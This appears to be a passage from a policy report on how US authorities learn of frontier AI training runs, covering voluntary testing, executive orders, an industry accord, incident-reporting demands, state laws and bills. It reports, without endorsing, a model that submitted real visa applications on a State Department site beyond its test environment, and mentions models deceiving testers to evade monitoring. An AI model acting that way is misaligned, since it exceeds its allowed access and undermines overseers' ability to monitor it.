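Since January 2025, no federal rule has required a company to tell the government that it plans a large training run. Officials now rely on voluntary testing agreements, a voluntary scheme for early access to finished models, an industry pledge, and a demand for incident reports, with no stated penalty for ignoring it. The 2023 order applied as soon as a company intended to train a very large model, while almost all later measures apply when a model is released or something goes wrong.

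The table shows whether a public authority would learn under each arrangement that a run of more than 10^26 operations was planned, under way or stopped. The first row covers the revoked system for comparison.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Planned? | Under way? | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and draft rule (revoked) | A plan to train | Yes | Yes | Only by comparing notices |
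| Commerce testing agreements (voluntary) | A major new model near release | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A planned release to partners | No | If the company asks about the model | No |
| Executive Order 14434 | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Industry accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | The company's own monitoring | No | No | No, reports go to the company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand (no stated penalty) | An incident involving a model | No | If an incident happens in training | If an incident was the cause |
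| FRONTIER Act, reported rewrite (bill) | Safety incidents, and AI systems building new models | Unclear | Possibly | If an incident was the cause |
| California's SB 53 | A release or a critical safety incident | No | If an incident happens | If an incident was the cause |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A release or a safety incident | No | If an incident happens | If an incident was the cause |
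| EU AI Act | Knowledge that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Usually | Yes | No specific duty |

The rule closest to the 2023 order is Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. The notice can come before training starts, but the requirement covers only models meant for the European market, and the notice goes to the Commission rather than the US government.

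California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and indicates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act requires similar reports within 72 hours.

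### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department still tests frontier models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and originally the US AI Safety Institute. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the office's parent agency, NIST, was to receive access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for making the results public.

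These agreements concern models that already exist, so they give a company no reason to mention a training run it is planning or has dropped. If a company handed over a model before deciding not to release it, the testers would know about the model and might have seen the behaviour that caused the decision. If the company decided first, the testers might never hear of it.

The centre is also short of money and leadership. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

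Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political considerations could lead to the centre's findings being changed or suppressed, while others think that closeness to the President could bring it more money and influence. The change makes little difference to what the government learns about training runs, because the centre can only pass on what companies give it.

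### Executive Order 14409

Trump created a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 and put security agencies in charge of it. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework with AI developers. Commerce, which ran the 2024 survey, had only a consulting role, through NIST. Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

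- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
- help the government choose those partners.

The order lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyber operations. The 10^26-operation threshold was public, so a company could check it before training started. The NSA's process needs a model to test, so it can't apply to a run that is still being planned.

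A company could, however, ask about a half-trained model. This is the only way the government might learn about a run in progress under Executive Order 14409, and the company chooses whether and when to ask. If it later stops the run, it has no duty to tell the government. The cyber test also leaves out other dangers. The developer in the earlier example, which stopped a run because the model was deceiving its testers, would have had little reason to approach the NSA unless the model was also good at hacking.

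The 30 days of access come just before a model's release, when the company has normally finished training it. Under the draft rule, a notice of 15 April 2024 would have covered the training of GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had given the government 30 days of access before the February 2025 release, officials would have first seen the model in January, about nine months after that notice. An earlier version of Executive Order 14409 asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). With 90 days, officials would have seen the model in November 2024, probably still after training had ended.

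Access under the new framework has one advantage over the draft rule. Government staff can test the model themselves, whereas the rule would have given BIS companies' own accounts of their red-team tests. The Congressional Research Service also expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Officials could therefore learn a good deal about how a company trained a finished model.

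The government would learn less about shelved models, because a model with no release date has no 30-day window. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the government could already have had access if the company was taking part in the framework and had planned to give the model to partners before 28 October. Otherwise, it would have had to learn of the decision from news reports.

The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, a risk that also worried BIS and the trade bodies in 2024.

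### What the refusal of licensing rules out

Under Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This is narrower than a ban on all compulsory oversight. The 2023 order only required companies to supply information, and did not let the government decide whether they could proceed, as a licence would.

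The clause also limits only what that one section authorizes. Executive Order 14409 separately preserves the powers Congress has given agencies, including those under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. BIS could therefore send developers another compulsory survey without conflicting with the order, although it would have to explain how the survey fit a policy of refusing "overly burdensome regulation".

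The administration has used compulsion in at least one case. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the voluntary framework with the government's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials were acting on one existing model, which they could do without a general system for finding out what companies are training.

Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include sharing information and joint testing. Officials who help protect the sites where companies train models may well hear about particular runs, but that will depend on which companies cooperate and how much those companies' staff choose to tell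 them.

### The order and accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with the heads of six technology companies. The order, numbered 14434 according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, imposes no duty on developers.

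Its only provision that could eventually affect reporting gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". Congress could use such a definition to decide which systems a later reporting law covers. In the meantime, the term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition would include a spam filter, so it doesn't help identify frontier runs.

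The agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has more substance. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and stop it from hacking other systems;
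2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies "during training and deployment", so a company that kept its promise would watch for trouble during a run. If staff stopped the run because of what they saw, the board committee should receive a report. The quoted text does not require the company to pass that report to the government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the whole arrangement is voluntary.

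The accord could still make compulsory reporting easier later. One weakness of the draft rule was that a company might have had no test result to report for a half-trained model if an engineer had only noticed something odd. Under the accord, the company should have a record, and an outside auditor should have checked the system that produced it. BIS could use section 705 to demand such records if it knew or suspected that they existed.

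The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress enacted the four layers as written, companies would have to monitor their runs and tell their boards about problems, but they still wouldn't have to tell the government. The six signatories don't include Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the world's largest computing clusters and would have had to report them under the 2023 order.

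### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its job includes reviewing how companies already report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relied on Reuters reporting.

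An incident occurred almost immediately, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the incident itself on 8 October.

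The next day the Force issued a statement on reporting, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) revealed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It required AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force presented this as a national security obligation that companies could not treat as voluntary. But the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called it the task force's first "action", and the quotation marks are Gold's.

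The demand has little legal force on its own. A task force without statutory authority cannot create a fine or a crime by issuing a statement, and a company that kept quiet would face much less legal risk than one that ignored a BIS survey in 2024. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, since the government is a major customer and has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a later message in which the Force's leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

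If every company complied in full, the government would hear about some stopped runs sooner than under the draft rule. After the incident of 20 September that made OpenAI stop a training run, the next quarterly notice would not have been due until 15 October. An immediate report would have arrived weeks earlier and described the incident itself, so officials would not have had to infer a problem from a missing entry.

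However, a company can report its model's behaviour "immediately" only after noticing it. The State Department learned of the May visa application more than four months after the model submitted it, and of the August ones at least five weeks after. A standing duty to describe current runs would not have solved this problem either.

The government would learn nothing from the demand about runs that end for other reasons. A company that abandons a model because it performs badly, as Meta reportedly considered doing with Behemoth, has not had an incident. Even a safety failure may fall outside the demand. Stan reports that the planned system should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) and other issues. If a half-trained model deceives its testers but never leaves the company's computers, a lawyer could reasonably argue that none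 of these has occurred. Whether such a case is covered will depend largely on what "other issues" means.

### What the Force has done since

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The four leaders put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The leaders discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan cites.

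The following day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents in training runs. Hoefer presents this guidance and the Force's demand as parts of a developing system of incident reports, and argues that the response may matter more than the visa applications did. He has a point, since federal agencies had not previously addressed training incidents so directly. But companies can ignore the guidance, and the Force has not yet announced how its own process will work.

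In November the Justice Department launched a related task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might misuse or compromise American AI. The task force could uncover a theft of model weights, but it has no role in tracking what developers train.

Michael's process could become mandatory without a new law. BIS could send companies its questions under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and companies that refused to answer would face the Act's penalties. BIS would need to connect incident reports to the Act's purposes, as it tried to do for red-team results in 2024. It could also ask about runs that companies had stopped. Nothing the Force has published so far suggests that it plans to use section 705.

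### The bills before Congress

The main bill on frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who challenged Raimondo over the reporting duty in 2024. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

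Companies would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build new models largely without people, and submit to audits of it. This proposal is the most likely to give the government information about training itself. A company that had to disclose that its AI systems were designing or running the training of a new model would presumably have to reveal that the model was in development. How early it would have to disclose this depends on wording that Trahan has not finalized. This part of the bill would not cover ordinary training runs managed by people.

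Other proposals apply later in a model's life. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require companies to evaluate certain models before deploying them. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. A Senate bill, S. 5601, deals with Pentagon suppliers, so it would not cover a developer with no defence business.

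All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The November elections improved the prospects for some of them. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and, with every member voting, 290 in the House. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, so a bill that Obernolte will not sign on to would be hard to pass into law.

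Some support crosses party lines. In November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. They want it to respond quickly to AI incidents, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and inform Congress. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports and for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Both proposals again focus on incidents or deployment.

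The new majorities can also get information without passing a law. Democrats have indicated they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. A committee could ask OpenAI for the test results behind its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, or ask every large developer to list the runs it has stopped since 2024. The secrecy clause in section 705 would not cover the answers, because the committee would get them directly from the companies, and it could decide what to publish.
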